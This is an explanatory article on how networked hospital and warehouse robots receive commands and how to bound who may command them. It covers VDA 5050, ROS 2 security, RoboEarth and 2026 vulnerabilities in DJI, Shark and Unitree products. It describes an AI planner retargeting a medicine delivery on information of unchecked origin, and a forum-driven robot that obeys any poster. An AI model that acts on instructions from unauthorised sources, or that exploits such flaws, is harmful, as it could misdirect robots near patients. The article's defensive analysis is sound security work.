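# Robots That Take Commands over a Network, and How to Bound the Authority to Command Them

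## How robots take orders over a network

A networked robot acts at least partly on instructions from an outside source, such as a server that assigns work to a whole fleet, an AI model in a data centre, a database shared by many robots, or a person at a desk in another building. Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011) reported in *A World Wide Web for Robots* that the warehouse company Kiva Systems had a thousand robots working from one shared model of their surroundings. Networked robots now also work around the public. Diligent Robotics (2026) says its hospital robot, Moxi, is in more than 25 US hospitals, and its parent company, Serve Robotics, claims to have over 2,000 robots across the country.

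In all these settings, the sender of an instruction may be far from the robot. These systems therefore need a concept of command authority, which is the right to make a robot do something, with limits on who may command it, which robot, which actions, where and for how long.

### A robot with medicine on board

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that delivers medicine. Its order, an example of command authority, is to carry a package from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The order allows the robot to drive along the public corridor and use its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package for another or deliver to a different station.

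This example robot has a top speed of 1.2 m/s, about the walking pace of the people around it. A fleet manager (software that assigns tasks and routes to many robots) sends it work. A large language model in the cloud, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, plans the robot's work by turning requests into steps. A remote helper can check on the robot when it gets stuck, and nurses and porters pass it all day.

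The combination is a composite, and real products divide the work differently. Diligent Robotics says all of Moxi's safety and autonomy behaviours run on the robot, so it can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi. The claim comes from a press release and no published test supports it, but it shows that using a cloud planner is a design choice.

### From the pharmacy to the motors

The command path runs from the sender of an instruction through the network, the planner and the controller to the motors. For Moxi, Diligent's hospital delivery robot, it begins with a pharmacist who requests a delivery, once per trip. The Robot Report, a trade news site, cites Diligent's figure of 20 to 26 minutes for Moxi's average task. An executive at Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits the robots there with more than 40,000 deliveries and 16,000 hours of saved staff time, or about 24 minutes per delivery. The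 hours were quite possibly calculated from the average task time.

The request goes to the fleet manager, which picks a robot and a route. The German car industry's association, VDA, sets out a common format for messages between fleet managers and robots in *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), so that one fleet manager can run robots from several makers. Engineers usually call the document VDA 5050. It treats a route as a graph whose nodes are points on the floor and whose edges are the stretches between them. The fleet manager holds the full graph and sends each robot only edges that the robot may use.

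It also releases the route a piece at a time. The robot may drive the released part but must stop at its last node unless another release arrives. The order can include the planned continuation as a preview, which the fleet manager can still change. Because wireless messages get lost, VDA tells fleet managers to assume that the robot has already driven the released part, and it considers the cancel message unreliable for the same reason. Each release therefore gives the robot authority to drive a short stretch of corridor, and the sender cannot count on being able to revoke it.

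The robot sends its status to the fleet manager when something relevant happens, such as passing a node or developing an error, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. At 1.2 m/s, a robot travels 36 metres in 30 seconds. On a long edge with nothing to report, the fleet manager's record of the robot's position could be off by that much, unless the installer has switched on an optional faster position feed.

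The planner turns "take this medicine to Nurse Station 101" into steps: go to the desk, find the right package, load it, drive, hand it over. It plans at the start of the task and again when the first plan stops working. A translator then converts the plan, which may be text or program code, into commands that the robot's software accepts. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that things can go wrong at each handoff. The request may be ambiguous, the planner may take an instruction from the wrong source, or the translator may turn a vague plan into a broader permission than the task needed. Even a valid command can reach the controller when carrying it out is unsafe.

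The software below the planner usually runs on the robot and at shorter intervals. Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source set of robot software, with a navigation package named Nav2. By default, Nav2 recomputes the whole path to the destination once a second, according to its *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*. A separate component follows that path and issues speed and steering commands, by default 20 times a second, according to Nav2's *Controller Server*. Below that component, a loop reads the wheel sensors and writes commands to the hardware, by default 100 times a second in ROS.

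| What the software or person decides | Typical interval | Distance at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Which delivery to make | 20 to 26 minutes | the whole trip |
| Which stretch of route to release | as traffic allows, with status at least every 30 s | up to 36 m between reports |
| The path to the destination | 1 s | 1.2 m |
| Speed and steering | 50 ms | 6 cm |
| Commands to the motors | 10 ms | 1.2 cm |

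Installers change these defaults, but their range, from tens of minutes to hundredths of a second, puts a practical limit on what a distant sender can do. A cloud service could take several seconds to choose a destination and few people would mind, but it would be a poor choice for sending motor commands every 10 ms over hospital Wi-Fi.

Latency is the delay between sending a message and its taking effect, and at walking pace it converts directly into floor. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the standard calculation for a warehouse robot moving at the same 1.2 m/s:

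stopping distance = speed × latency + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration) + margin

At 1.2 m/s, a robot with a latency of 0.25 s between sensing and control travels 0.30 m before it starts to brake, then another 0.45 m while braking at 1.6 m/s². Adding a margin of 0.2 m brings the total to 0.95 m. If the decision to stop comes from the remote helper and takes a full second to have any effect, the robot travels 1.2 m before braking, and the total grows to 1.85 m with the same brakes and floor. These inputs are illustrations from Or, who runs a company named STATE16, not measurements, and a heavy load or a wet floor would make the braking worse. But any robot moving at this speed travels another 12 cm for every extra tenth of a second of delay.

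### Who may be at the other end

The term "remote sender" covers very different parties. The pharmacist wants an outcome and does not care how the robot steers. The remote helper either drives the robot (teleoperation) or advises it and answers its questions, such as "is that door open?", while the robot controls its own motion (remote assistance).

When a person takes over, the other senders need to know. Under VDA 5050, the robot reports its operating mode. In automatic mode, the fleet manager is in full control. In "intervened" mode, a person can steer through a control panel while the robot keeps its order. The fleet manager may still queue orders for later, but the only immediate action it may send is a cancellation. In manual mode, the robot drops its order and the fleet manager must not send orders or actions. The mode therefore shows who is in control at a given moment, but VDA 5050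 does not cover whether the person at the panel should be there.

An AI planner makes it less clear who authored a command. The pharmacist asked for a delivery, but no human chose the steps, and the model may have drawn on camera images, speech or retrieved documents to choose them. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore treat the planner's output as a proposal from an untrusted source, even when the model runs on the hospital's own machines.

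A knowledge base can affect what a robot does without sending it orders. In RoboEarth, the system that Waibel and colleagues built, one hospital robot could upload what it had learned about serving a patient a drink. Another could download this recipe as a starting point, and its own software would turn the recipe into motions. If the entry for where the bed stands is wrong, it will affect where the second robot drives.

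The manufacturer's update service is also a remote sender, although it doesn't request deliveries. Diligent Robotics says that experience from its fleet goes to a cloud training system, which improves the model that guides Moxi's navigation and recovery from mishaps, and that hospitals receive the result as software updates. An update can alter how a robot responds to every later command. If all safety and autonomy software runs on board, the update service probably has more control over the robot than any other remote sender, because it can replace the software that would otherwise resist commands from the rest of the network.

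### Four ways a command can go wrong

The defence against forged commands is authentication, which means checking who sent a message. The usual tool is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the message and that nobody altered it afterwards. Chepuri and Srivastava note that the signed mission may still be unsafe, badly written or far too broad. A hospital can't assume that a robot with a standard interface has this protection. VDA 5050 leaves security to whoever configures the message server, so a robot can comply with it fully and still accept a forged order.

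A genuine command can also come from someone with no right to give it, such as a porter with a valid login who calls the robot away to another ward. Authorisation is the check on whether a sender may order a particular action from a particular robot at that time. In Chepuri and Srivastava's scenario, the planner switches the delivery from Station 101 to Station 103 because of information it came across on the way, which might even have been true. The system did not check whether the source of that information was allowed to change the destination. A collision monitor would not have caught the switch, since driving to Station 103 was as safe as driving to Station 101.

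Some commands are dangerous in the robot's current surroundings even though the right person gave them and the rules permit them. In a case described by Or, the robot's map is out of date. The planner proposes a shortcut, and a check on the wording passes it because nothing in the request is malicious. The controller may accept it too if it treats the old map as current. In the hospital version, someone has parked a linen trolley round the corner. If the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor and needs 0.95 m to stop, it should not proceed at that speed, whoever gave the order.

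Safety functions protect against this kind of fault. These are functions, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, that engineers build to a stated reliability and keep separate from ordinary control. (A safety filter, which is on-board software that changes a command as little as needed to stay within limits, is a related device.) Nav2's path follower also accepts a speed limit, which an external server can send as a message, but this limit is not separate from ordinary control. It is useful for slowing robots outside a children's ward, but it would be weak protection because it would depend on the server, the network and the same software that drives the robot. VDA warns readers not to treat its interface as a safety standard.

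The last fault is a good command that arrives late or never arrives. For orders and cancellations, VDA 5050 uses a "best effort" setting, which does not guarantee delivery. Order updates are numbered, so the robot can reject one that is older than the version it has and carry on. If the connection drops, the robot keeps its order, drives to the last released node and stops there.

When a robot cannot safely continue, it enters a fallback state, such as stopped. A car might pull over, and a drone might land. Stopping is usually harmless in a wide corridor but may not be in a lift doorway or in front of a fire door, and wherever the robot stops, the medicine misses its 14:30 deadline. ROS 2 lets designers name backup controllers that take over when the running one reports an error, but a controller that is smoothly following an out-of-date instruction has no error to report, so the backup does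 not take over.

The remedies can interfere with each other. A robot that refuses any order it cannot verify will also refuse legitimate orders when the hospital's key server is down. A limit that nobody can override will eventually stop the robot from moving when a nurse needs it to move. An emergency stop that everyone can reach can also be used by someone who is just annoyed by the robot.

The pharmacist knows the reason for the delivery and the fleet manager has the traffic information, but both reach the robot over a wireless link. The motor controller responds faster, within hundredths of a second, but has no information about which ward is waiting. The nurse two metres away can see the trolley but may not know the purpose of the trip. Their instructions and responses are usually compatible, so it hardly matters which takes priority. When they conflict, one has to prevail, and there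 are serious arguments for giving the last word to the network, a check on the sender's rights, fixed limits on the robot, a check on what the command means, a remote human, or the people in the corridor.

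## The case for giving the network wide authority

A delivery robot leaving the hospital pharmacy can detect only what is within range of its sensors. The fleet manager receives reports from every robot in the building, so when one finds a lift out of order, the fleet manager can reroute the others before they queue outside it. The core argument for central control is that the network has the most information and is the only place where a decision about one robot can take account of all the others.

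Traffic management is the benefit with the best track record. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor may each wait indefinitely for the other (a deadlock), and software with access to both routes can reroute one of them. Waibel and colleagues credited the shared model in Kiva's warehouses with reliable navigation and rapid deployment despite tight budgets. Traffic is easier to manage in a warehouse than in a hospital ward, though, because the warehouse's owner decides who walks through it.

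Central computing also allows lighter robots. Robohub's *Rapyuta* (2013) introduced an open-source system that gave each robot a software "clone" on a server to do its heavy computing. Planning and mapping can run on the server because they have no hard real-time deadline, so a slightly late answer is still useful. A robot with less computing on board can run longer on its battery and may cost less, although Robohub gave no figures for either. Several robots could also share one computing environment, for instance to build a common map.

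### How one robot's lesson reaches another

Rapyuta was part of RoboEarth, a European research project that began in 2009 and built a shared database for robots. Waibel and colleagues ran an early test in a maze of 48 squares, with two makes of football-playing robot that had different wheels and incompatible software. The first robot wandered at random and kept a table that scored each possible move from each square. When it reached the target, it uploaded the table. The next robot downloaded the table, used it to choose moves, corrected its scores and uploaded it again. After several rounds the scores stopped changing, and every robot could take the shortest route.

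In another test, a robot arm with accurate sensors worked out the radius and axis of a cupboard door's swing and uploaded them. A second robot with poorer sensors downloaded those values and opened the same kind of door. It followed a precomputed path without correcting itself on the way, so a wrong value in the database would have sent its arm along the wrong arc.

Serving a drink requires a sequence of such actions, which RoboEarth stored as an "action recipe". *The RoboEarth language*, by Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, describes how a robot finds and uses one. The recipe for serving a drink has five steps: move to the bottle, grasp it, move to the patient, hold out the bottle and open the gripper. Some steps are recipes themselves. The steps don't specify wheel speeds or joint angles, so robots with different bodies can use the same recipe. Each recipe also lists what a robot needs to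 follow it, such as an arm, a moving base, and the data to recognise a bottle.

The robot has a matching description of itself, which covers where its sensors and joints are, what they are for (certain joints form a gripper, for example) and which software is installed. When the robot asks the database for a recipe, it sends this description along, and a reasoning program compares it with the recipe. The program is built on KnowRob, a system that stores a robot's knowledge as formal statements and draws conclusions from them.

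Suppose the recipe calls for a map of the room. The database has a flat map, which needs an ordinary laser scanner, and a three-dimensional one, which needs a tilting scanner. From its stored categories, the program can infer that either would count as a map. It then checks what each map needs and picks the flat one, because this robot's scanner does not tilt. The same rule applies to every requirement:

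a requirement is met if the robot already has what it calls for, or if the database holds an item that supplies it and all of that item's own requirements are met

The program repeats the check until it finds a combination with nothing missing. The robot then downloads what it lacks and breaks the recipe into smaller actions until each one corresponds to a program it can run. For the drink, three programs were enough: navigate, move the gripper and open the gripper. The recipe does not contain the exact path of the arm, so even in this highly centralised design, the robot works out the last stage of the command path on board.

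The team showed the system to the public at a workshop in Eindhoven in January 2011. A robot named Amigo stood in a mock-up hospital room. It had basic skills in moving, seeing and mapping but no information about the room, the objects or the task. When it received the written command "ServeADrink", it downloaded the recipe, a map with the last known positions of objects, and the data to recognise the bottle, bed and cabinet. It used the bottle's last known position to decide where to search first. Once it had detected one side of the bed, it worked out the rest from the stored dimensions, and it went on to serve the drink.

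That shows the method can work, but not how often. Tenorth and colleagues considered a quantitative evaluation "hardly possible", because a measure such as completion time would mostly reflect the robot's hardware. A success rate over many rooms and bottles would still have been informative. Waibel and colleagues also warned that more information does not automatically make a robot perform better.

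Waibel and colleagues expected a global network of this kind to worsen existing legal, moral, privacy and safety problems and to create new ones, but they judged these risks to be "currently dwarfed by the technical challenges". That was reasonable in 2011, when it was hard to get a robot to find the bottle at all, but it is less reasonable for a fleet that already works in hospitals.

### What a successful match leaves open

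Tenorth and colleagues acknowledge that the matching procedure can't guarantee success and can only detect that something is definitely missing. A robot with a worn gripper would pass, for example, because it still has a gripper. At best, a match establishes that the robot can do the task. The procedure doesn't address whether the robot is authorised to do it.

One of Waibel and colleagues' scenarios shows the gap. A robot finds the door of a hospital room closed and asks for help. An operator opens the door by steering the robot's arm with a joystick, and the system saves the movements as a recipe for opening a hospital room door. Later, a second robot finds the door to the hospital's kitchen area closed, recognises a similar situation and uses what the first robot learned. This is an impressive example of learning, but the operator approved opening one door, on one occasion, and nobody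 has decided that robots may enter the kitchen. The medicine robot's order bars it from private offices, yet an office door would match the recipe just as well.

The language could probably express such a rule. It can match any property that its logic can describe, so a recipe might require a robot "cleared for the kitchen". But the recipe's author writes the requirements, and whether a robot meets them is judged from its description of itself. The hospital, which is responsible for the kitchen, has no role in the matching unless somebody adds one.

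A recipe or a map can also be wrong. RoboEarth partly guards against old information by storing a time with each sighting of an object and treating the position as less certain as the sighting ages. A bottle last seen two seconds ago is probably still on the cupboard, but by the next day it may well be gone. The robot also keeps a local model of its surroundings, which its own sensors update tens of times a second, while the central database sends updates at most once a second. At 1.2 m/s, a robot would travel at least 1.2 m between central updates and no more than 12 cm between local ones. If the database has a bed in the wrong place, the sensors have a decent chance of catching the mistake in time, but they can't help if the database lists the wrong patient for that bed.

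A correct recipe may still be unsafe in a particular room. The drink recipe lists the data needed to recognise a bottle, a bed and a cabinet, and its actions require an arm and a moving base, but it has no entry for the patient's condition. A patient waiting for surgery may not be allowed to drink anything, so a robot that correctly delivers the bottle could harm them.

### What the server decides and what the vehicle decides

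RoboEarth was a research project, and commercial fleets more often use an interface such as VDA 5050. Its current release is version 3.0.0, according to *What is the VDA 5050?*, a page from IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work. VDA (2026) announced it on 20 April and described it as the first release to take account of robots that navigate freely.

| Decision | Fleet manager | Robot |
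|---|---|---|
| Job | Assigns it, and may interrupt it for charging | Accepts or rejects the order |
| Route | Chooses the points to pass | Follows a set path, or plans its own between the points |
| Shared space | Draws zones and grants access | Asks before it enters a controlled zone |
| Speed in a zone | Sets a maximum | Obeys the lowest limit where zones overlap |
| Maps | Orders downloads and is responsible for having the right version in use | Stores the maps and reports which it has |
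| Position | Receives reports | Works out where it is |

Under the new version, the fleet manager gives less detailed commands. It can close an area, make a corridor one-way or require permission to enter, and a capable robot plans its own path within those rules. The robot shares its planned path with the fleet manager, which uses it to manage traffic. This division seems sensible because the robot has more current information about the floor, while the fleet manager has every robot's plans.

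The controlled zones come closest to bounded command authority. Suppose the hospital makes its lift lobby a "release" zone. A robot on its way there adds a request to its status message, and the fleet manager grants, queues or rejects it. If no answer comes in time, the robot must stay out, even if its order already includes a point inside the lobby. A grant can have an expiry time, and the fleet manager can extend or revoke the grant. If permission ends while the robot is in the lobby, the robot stops, carries on or leaves, according to a rule the zone's designer chose in advance. The fleet manager must treat a revoked permission as still in force until the robot confirms the change, since the message may not have arrived.

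This limits where a robot may go and for how long, but it does much less to control who gives the orders. VDA lists ten situations in which a robot must reject an order. For example, the order may be malformed or out of date, or it may call for an action the robot can't perform, a point it can't reach or a map it doesn't have. All ten concern whether the order is consistent and feasible, not whether the sender had the right to give it. VDA's instructions for renewing a robot's security certificates state that the robot cannot verify the sender of an immediate command. Fifteen years after RoboEarth's demonstration, a robot that follows the interface still mostly checks whether it can carry out an order.

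### Taking orders from a forum

AI models have made central command easier to use but harder to bound. AutoRT used them to interpret scenes and propose tasks for more than 20 robots in several buildings, and it collected 77,000 demonstrations in seven months. *AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the source of this summary, presents a later system that goes further and lets robots take commands from posts on an online forum.

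A user writes a post that mentions a robot's name, such as "@quadruped". A software agent checks the forum every 30 seconds by default, and a language model extracts the command from the post. A second model, which handles images as well as text, then chooses from a short list of the robot's available actions. After each action, it checks the result and chooses again until it judges the command fulfilled. The agent then posts a summary as a reply. The team connected this system to a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both made by Unitree. The models can run in the cloud or locally, and users can switch between the two just by changing the settings.

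People can give instructions in ordinary language without training, several robots can follow the same discussion, and the forum keeps a permanent record that anyone can search. The short action list also limits what commands can do. The four-legged robot can only move, perform two gestures, do a backflip and take pictures, no matter how a command is worded. But a medicine robot could cause trouble just by moving.

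Liu and colleagues are open about how few checks their prototype had:

| Check | Status in AgentRob |
|---|---|
| The post mentions the robot's name | Built |
| Posts by software agents carry a label | Built |
| Only accounts with an operator role may give commands | Proposed |
| A filter rejects dangerous commands | Proposed |
| Each account has a limit on how often it may give commands | Proposed |
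| The robot has a physical boundary and a hardware emergency stop | Proposed |

The first check establishes which robot a post is for, but anyone who can post can type a robot's name. The labels help readers tell agents from people and stop agents from answering each other in a loop. Neither the check nor the labels establish whether the poster is authorised to command the robot. The forum software already has roles for administrators, moderators and guests, so an authorisation check would have been an ordinary addition, and Liu and colleagues recommend one for any serious deployment.

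Authorisation would not stop the robot from acting on an order that nobody gave, because, as Liu and colleagues warn, the language model may misread a post or extract a command that was never there. If the model is unavailable, a simpler program takes whatever text follows the robot's name as the command, so the robot keeps accepting orders without the model.

Stopping the robot through the same channel would also be difficult. The agent handles one command at a time, and its published procedure skips discussions it has already processed, so replying "stop" under the original post would have no effect. A new post would have to wait until the current command finished. Liu and colleagues do say that the system is unsuitable for real-time control, and this limitation is acceptable in a laboratory demonstration with a few robots. But a hospital that let staff request deliveries in a group chat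 could easily build a system with the same limitation without noticing.

### One wrong entry, a hundred robots

The main objection to central authority is that mistakes spread the same way lessons do. One wrong entry in the shared database can mislead every robot that downloads it, and anyone who takes control of the server can command the whole fleet. Advocates reply that a central system is easier to inspect and repair.

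In *Building Knowledge-enabled Cloud Robotics Applications using the Ubiquitous Network Robot Platform*, Tenorth, Kamei and colleagues connected RoboEarth to a platform for controlling robots remotely. They tested it in a mock-up convenience store, where robots answered customers' questions about products. Because the robots' knowledge is separate from their compiled programs, an expert can correct a map or a task description remotely and send the correction to robots in many locations. A robot that lacks an answer can also ask a human operator, who adds the answer to the database for other robots to use.

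Some invented numbers help to show when this reply works. Suppose a hospital group has 100 robots, all delivered with the same faulty setting. If one technician needs half an hour per robot, the average robot waits about 25 hours, and the fleet spends about 2,500 robot-hours with the fault. A central update that takes ten minutes would cut this to about 17 robot-hours. Now suppose someone enters a wrong value meant for a single robot and nobody notices for three hours. By then the exposure is three robot-hours if the value stayed on that robot, but 300 if the network copied it to the whole fleet. A fast repair can't reduce this exposure, because it builds up before the repair starts.

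Central control works best against faults that every robot would have had anyway, and worst against faults that it spreads itself. When it spreads a fault, how soon somebody notices matters most. Tenorth, Kamei and colleagues expect software errors or unexpected results to reveal some failures, and others to be noticed only when a customer or the shopkeeper complains. A complaint may come soon enough in a shop, but a hospital would not want to learn of a wrong delivery address that way.

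The damage also depends on how widely an entry applies. In the convenience-store design, robots of the same type share motions, robots in one store share a map, and all the stores of a brand share a product catalogue. A mistake in the map affects only one store, while one in the motions may reach every robot of that type. Central knowledge can be divided in this way, and a hospital group has little reason to let an edit at one site move robots at another.

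VDA 5050 has some useful tools for repair. Downloading a map and putting it into use are separate steps, so an operator could try a new version on one robot before switching the rest. The old version can stay on the robot, disabled, in case the operator needs it again. New sets of zones also start out disabled, and nobody may alter a set once it has an identifier, so it is possible to tell later which rules a robot had. If a pipe bursts, the fleet manager can close the corridor to every robot that supports closed zones, though not all robots do. Messages can get lost, but the robots report which maps and zones they are using, so the fleet manager can see which robots missed a change. However, the interface doesn't require anyone to review a change first, and a closed zone drawn in the wrong place would stop every robot inside it.

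It is hard to find evidence that would settle the dispute, such as a fleet operator's record of bad updates and how long each one lasted. The case for central repair rests on sensible designs and a few demonstrations, and much of the case against it rests on reasoning about what could go wrong. On that basis, central repair seems to deal fairly well with honest mistakes, provided that someone tests changes on a few robots first. It is a poor defense against a seized server, because whoever breaches a robot cloud may also gain control of the repair tools. The robots would then need some protection that the server cannot switch off.

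## The case for checking who sends a command and what they may order

Security engineers want a robot to check every command before acting on it, even if the command appears to come from its own fleet manager. Most of a robot's other protections are software or settings, and an intruder who can send commands or change the software may be able to switch them off. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) distinguishes safety, which concerns the harm a robot may do to its surroundings, from security, which stops the surroundings from interfering with the robot. It treats security as a prerequisite for safe operation.

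GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), an entry in a public register of software flaws, supports this view. It describes an industrial controller made by SICK whose default password let people disable safety features. Engineers can build a protective stop to a very high standard of reliability, but that standard covers the failure of parts and does not cover someone using the password to disable the stop.

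Security has to come first only for protections that a network message can reach. A bumper switch wired straight to the brakes, for example, has no password but still works after someone has taken over the robot's computer. On a robot that receives software updates over Wi-Fi, though, a network message can probably reach most of the protections.

### From identity to revocation

When the medicine robot receives an order to go to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, it first needs to know which device it is talking to. Each robot and server holds a secret key, ideally in a chip that never releases it, and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a particular device, such as robot 14. When the robot and the fleet manager connect, each sends the other a fresh random number to sign, and a correct signature proves that the signer holds the key. Both must check,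 because a robot that never checks the server will obey a false one. Each robot also needs its own key, because if a whole product line shares one, a valid signature proves only that the sender is a robot of that model or someone who has extracted the key from one.

The two sides then agree on a temporary key for the session. They use it to encrypt messages, so that outsiders can't read them, and to attach a short code that the receiver recomputes to detect changes. In a hospital, encryption protects patients' privacy, but the code matters more for the robot's motion, because someone who can change the robot's destination can do more physical harm than an eavesdropper who learns that it is going to Station 101.

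A genuine order can still cause trouble if someone records it and replays it the next day. The usual remedy is to number the messages and include the number in the protected part, so the robot can reject any number it has already accepted. VDA 5050's order numbers don't provide this protection, because without a signature a stranger can fill in the next number.

Authorisation begins once the robot knows who is asking. A hospital might set its permissions like this:

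| Sender | Order a delivery | Set a speed limit | Steer directly | Install software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI planner | Propose only | No | No | No |
| Remote helper | No | No | During an open session | No |
| Manufacturer's update service | No | No | No | Yes, if signed |

The robot refuses anything the table does not allow. The last column needs particular care because new software can rewrite the other three. The robot should check the manufacturer's signature on each update and reject older versions, since an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

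Narrow permissions also reduce what a thief can do with a stolen login. Suppose a hospital group has 100 robots, five on each of 20 wards. A thief with one ward's login could command all 100 if it works for every robot, but only five if it is limited to that ward.

Permissions also need an end. The right to make this delivery could expire at 14:30, with no further message from anyone. Revocation, which withdraws a permission early, is harder, because the robot has to hear about it. If the message never arrives, the permission lasts until it expires:

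distance driven on a withdrawn permission ≤ speed × time left before expiry

A robot moving at 1.2 m/s can drive another 36 metres after its order is withdrawn if its permit has 30 seconds left, and 720 metres if it has ten minutes left. But if the robot loses its signal for 45 seconds in a lift, a 30-second permit runs out between floors. The hospital therefore has to choose between a robot that obeys a withdrawn order for longer and one that stops more often because it can't get a new permit.

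### ROS 2 with its security switched on and off

A ROS 2 robot runs many programs, called nodes, that exchange messages under named topics. One node might publish laser readings and another wheel speeds. Most ROS 2 systems carry these messages with DDS, an industry standard for sending data between programs without a central server. DDS Security extends that standard, and SROS2 is the set of tools that creates the keys and files DDS Security needs.

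DDS Security covers most of the steps above. When programs connect, they exchange certificates and sign each other's random numbers. They then encrypt and authenticate their messages. Two signed files control access. The governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether programs without a certificate may join. The permissions file lists the topics that each certificate holder may publish or read, with a start and an end date. On the medicine robot, the program that talks to the fleet manager could be allowed to send destinations to the navigation software but not wheel speeds to the motors. A stranger who took over that program could send the robot to the wrong ward but could not steer it directly.

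These permissions are still fairly coarse. They apply to topics, not to the values in the messages, so a program allowed to publish wheel speeds can publish 0.2 m/s or 1.2 m/s. Programs that run in the same process usually share one set of permissions, so if a developer puts the planner and the motor controller together for performance, the planner gains the controller's permissions. DDS Security also identifies the program that sent a message, not the person behind it. When the pharmacist's request reaches the wheels, it may carry only the navigation software's identity, unless the hospital's own programs pass the pharmacist's name along.

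SROS2 has a command that observes a running robot and writes a policy allowing everything it observes. If a debugging tool is running at the time, the policy allows that too. By default, SROS2 has issued certificates valid for ten years, which may be longer than the robot lasts. Some DDS products accept a list of revoked certificates, but someone has to deliver the list to every robot. If a product checks certificates only when a connection is made, the connection stays open even after its certificate is revoked.

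All of this is off by default. An installer has to create the keys, switch security on and choose the strict setting, under which a program without valid security files cannot start. Under the permissive setting, the program starts without protection. With security off, any program that can reach the robot's DDS network can list its topics, read its sensors and publish commands. The motor controller cannot distinguish a wheel-speed command sent by the navigation software from one sent by a visitor's laptop.

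Robots have been exposed on networks before. In the original ROS, programs found one another through a directory called the master, which required no password. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) describes how researchers searched the public internet for open masters and took over one robot with its owner's consent. They also found two of their own robots, a Baxter and a drone, that nobody had meant to put online. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) recorded that mobile robots made by MiR exposed their internal ROS network on every connection, including poorly secured Wi-Fi.

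A robot with a protected internal network can still take commands from strangers if the program that relays outside messages doesn't check who sent them. The G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, has a bridge that carries outside messages into its DDS network. According to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, the bridge did not authenticate senders. Switching on DDS Security might not have helped much, because the bridge would have needed its own valid certificate to work and would have passed on a stranger's command under that certificate. In a hospital fleet, a similar bridge carries messages from the fleet manager into the robot, so it has to check the original sender.

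### The right to ask and the right to command

DDS permissions have no way to express that one robot may ask another for help but may not order it to stop what it is doing. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, propose a design that can. In one of their examples, a delivery robot reaches a secured door that it can't open. It looks in a shared register, finds a robot that can and sends a request, to which four kinds of authority apply:

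- Request authority covers whether the delivery robot may ask at all.
- Execution authority covers whether the second robot may open the door for this request. The second robot decides, according to its own policy and current state, so it can refuse a robot that had every right to ask.
- Override authority covers whether the request may displace other work. It can be absent, give the request priority, let it interrupt other work, or apply only in emergencies.
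- Audit authority covers whether the request and its result must go on record, and whether the record belongs to the robot, the fleet or a human supervisor.

For the door, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. The robots' combined policies then return one of three verdicts: allow, deny or send to a person for review. The fleet software cannot silently overrule a robot's refusal and must escalate the conflict.

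If robot A may ask B to act, and B may ask C, that does not give A the right to ask C, and each request has to pass its own check. This rule is sensible for a hospital, where a porter's phone may send requests to a fleet manager that can command every robot, because the phone should not gain the same power. It leaves a gap, since B might ask C for something only because A requested it, and C would receive a valid request from B. The record would at least show where the chain of requests began, which helps when reviewing what happened.

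Revocation is the weakest part of the design. A person can withdraw authority, and it also lapses when the task ends or when a robot fails too often, but the change takes effect only at the next request and does not interrupt an action already under way. If the hospital treats a whole delivery as one request, a robot could continue without authority for most of the 20 to 26 minutes a typical Moxi task takes. If each released stretch of corridor is a separate request, the robot would finish a ten-metre stretch in just over eight seconds. Each robot also has an interface through which a person nearby can intervene, so an urgent stop presumably need not wait, but anyone who copies the design should check this.

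Qin and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of four robots, with 100 runs for each of three architectures. Their design completed 93% of tasks, about the same as the central controller's 94%. An average of 0.40 actions per run went ahead despite failing a policy check in their design, compared with 1.66 with the central controller. But the team built both of the systems it compared against, as it acknowledges, and the simulation had no physics or lost messages.

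Removing parts of the design one at a time was more informative. Without the trust checks, conflicts over who was in charge rose from 1.18 to 1.65 per run. Task success also rose, from 95% to 97%. That rise is small enough to be noise, but some increase would be expected because the checks no longer blocked legitimate requests. Checks sometimes refuse people who should get through, and a hospital would want to know how often before relying on them.

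### Genuine credentials, wrong robot

Four commercial products failed at this kind of check in 2026. In three of them, authentication worked at least in part, and the sender had a genuine account or key. Authorisation was missing because the manufacturer's cloud service did not check which robots that account or key covered.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to help extract the token that proved he owned it. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which retells a Popular Science report, reports that DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could view strangers' cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of their homes. The servers should have checked that the robot in each request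 belonged to the token's holder.

SharkNinja gave each of its Shark vacuums a certificate for connecting to Amazon's cloud but did not restrict the certificate to that vacuum. Anyone with one vacuum's certificate could therefore send commands to others in the same cloud region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. A researcher known as tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816 replied to a probe of the command feature. Those replies suggest how many vacuums might have been vulnerable, but he ran commands only on vacuums he had bought.

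Unitree's cloud service gave the secret key of a G1 EDU robot to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the robot belonged to that account. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme used that key and a further flaw to gain full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, starting from Bluetooth range. He also showed that one compromised robot could attack the next. Researchers had described a similar risk in several Unitree models a year earlier, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

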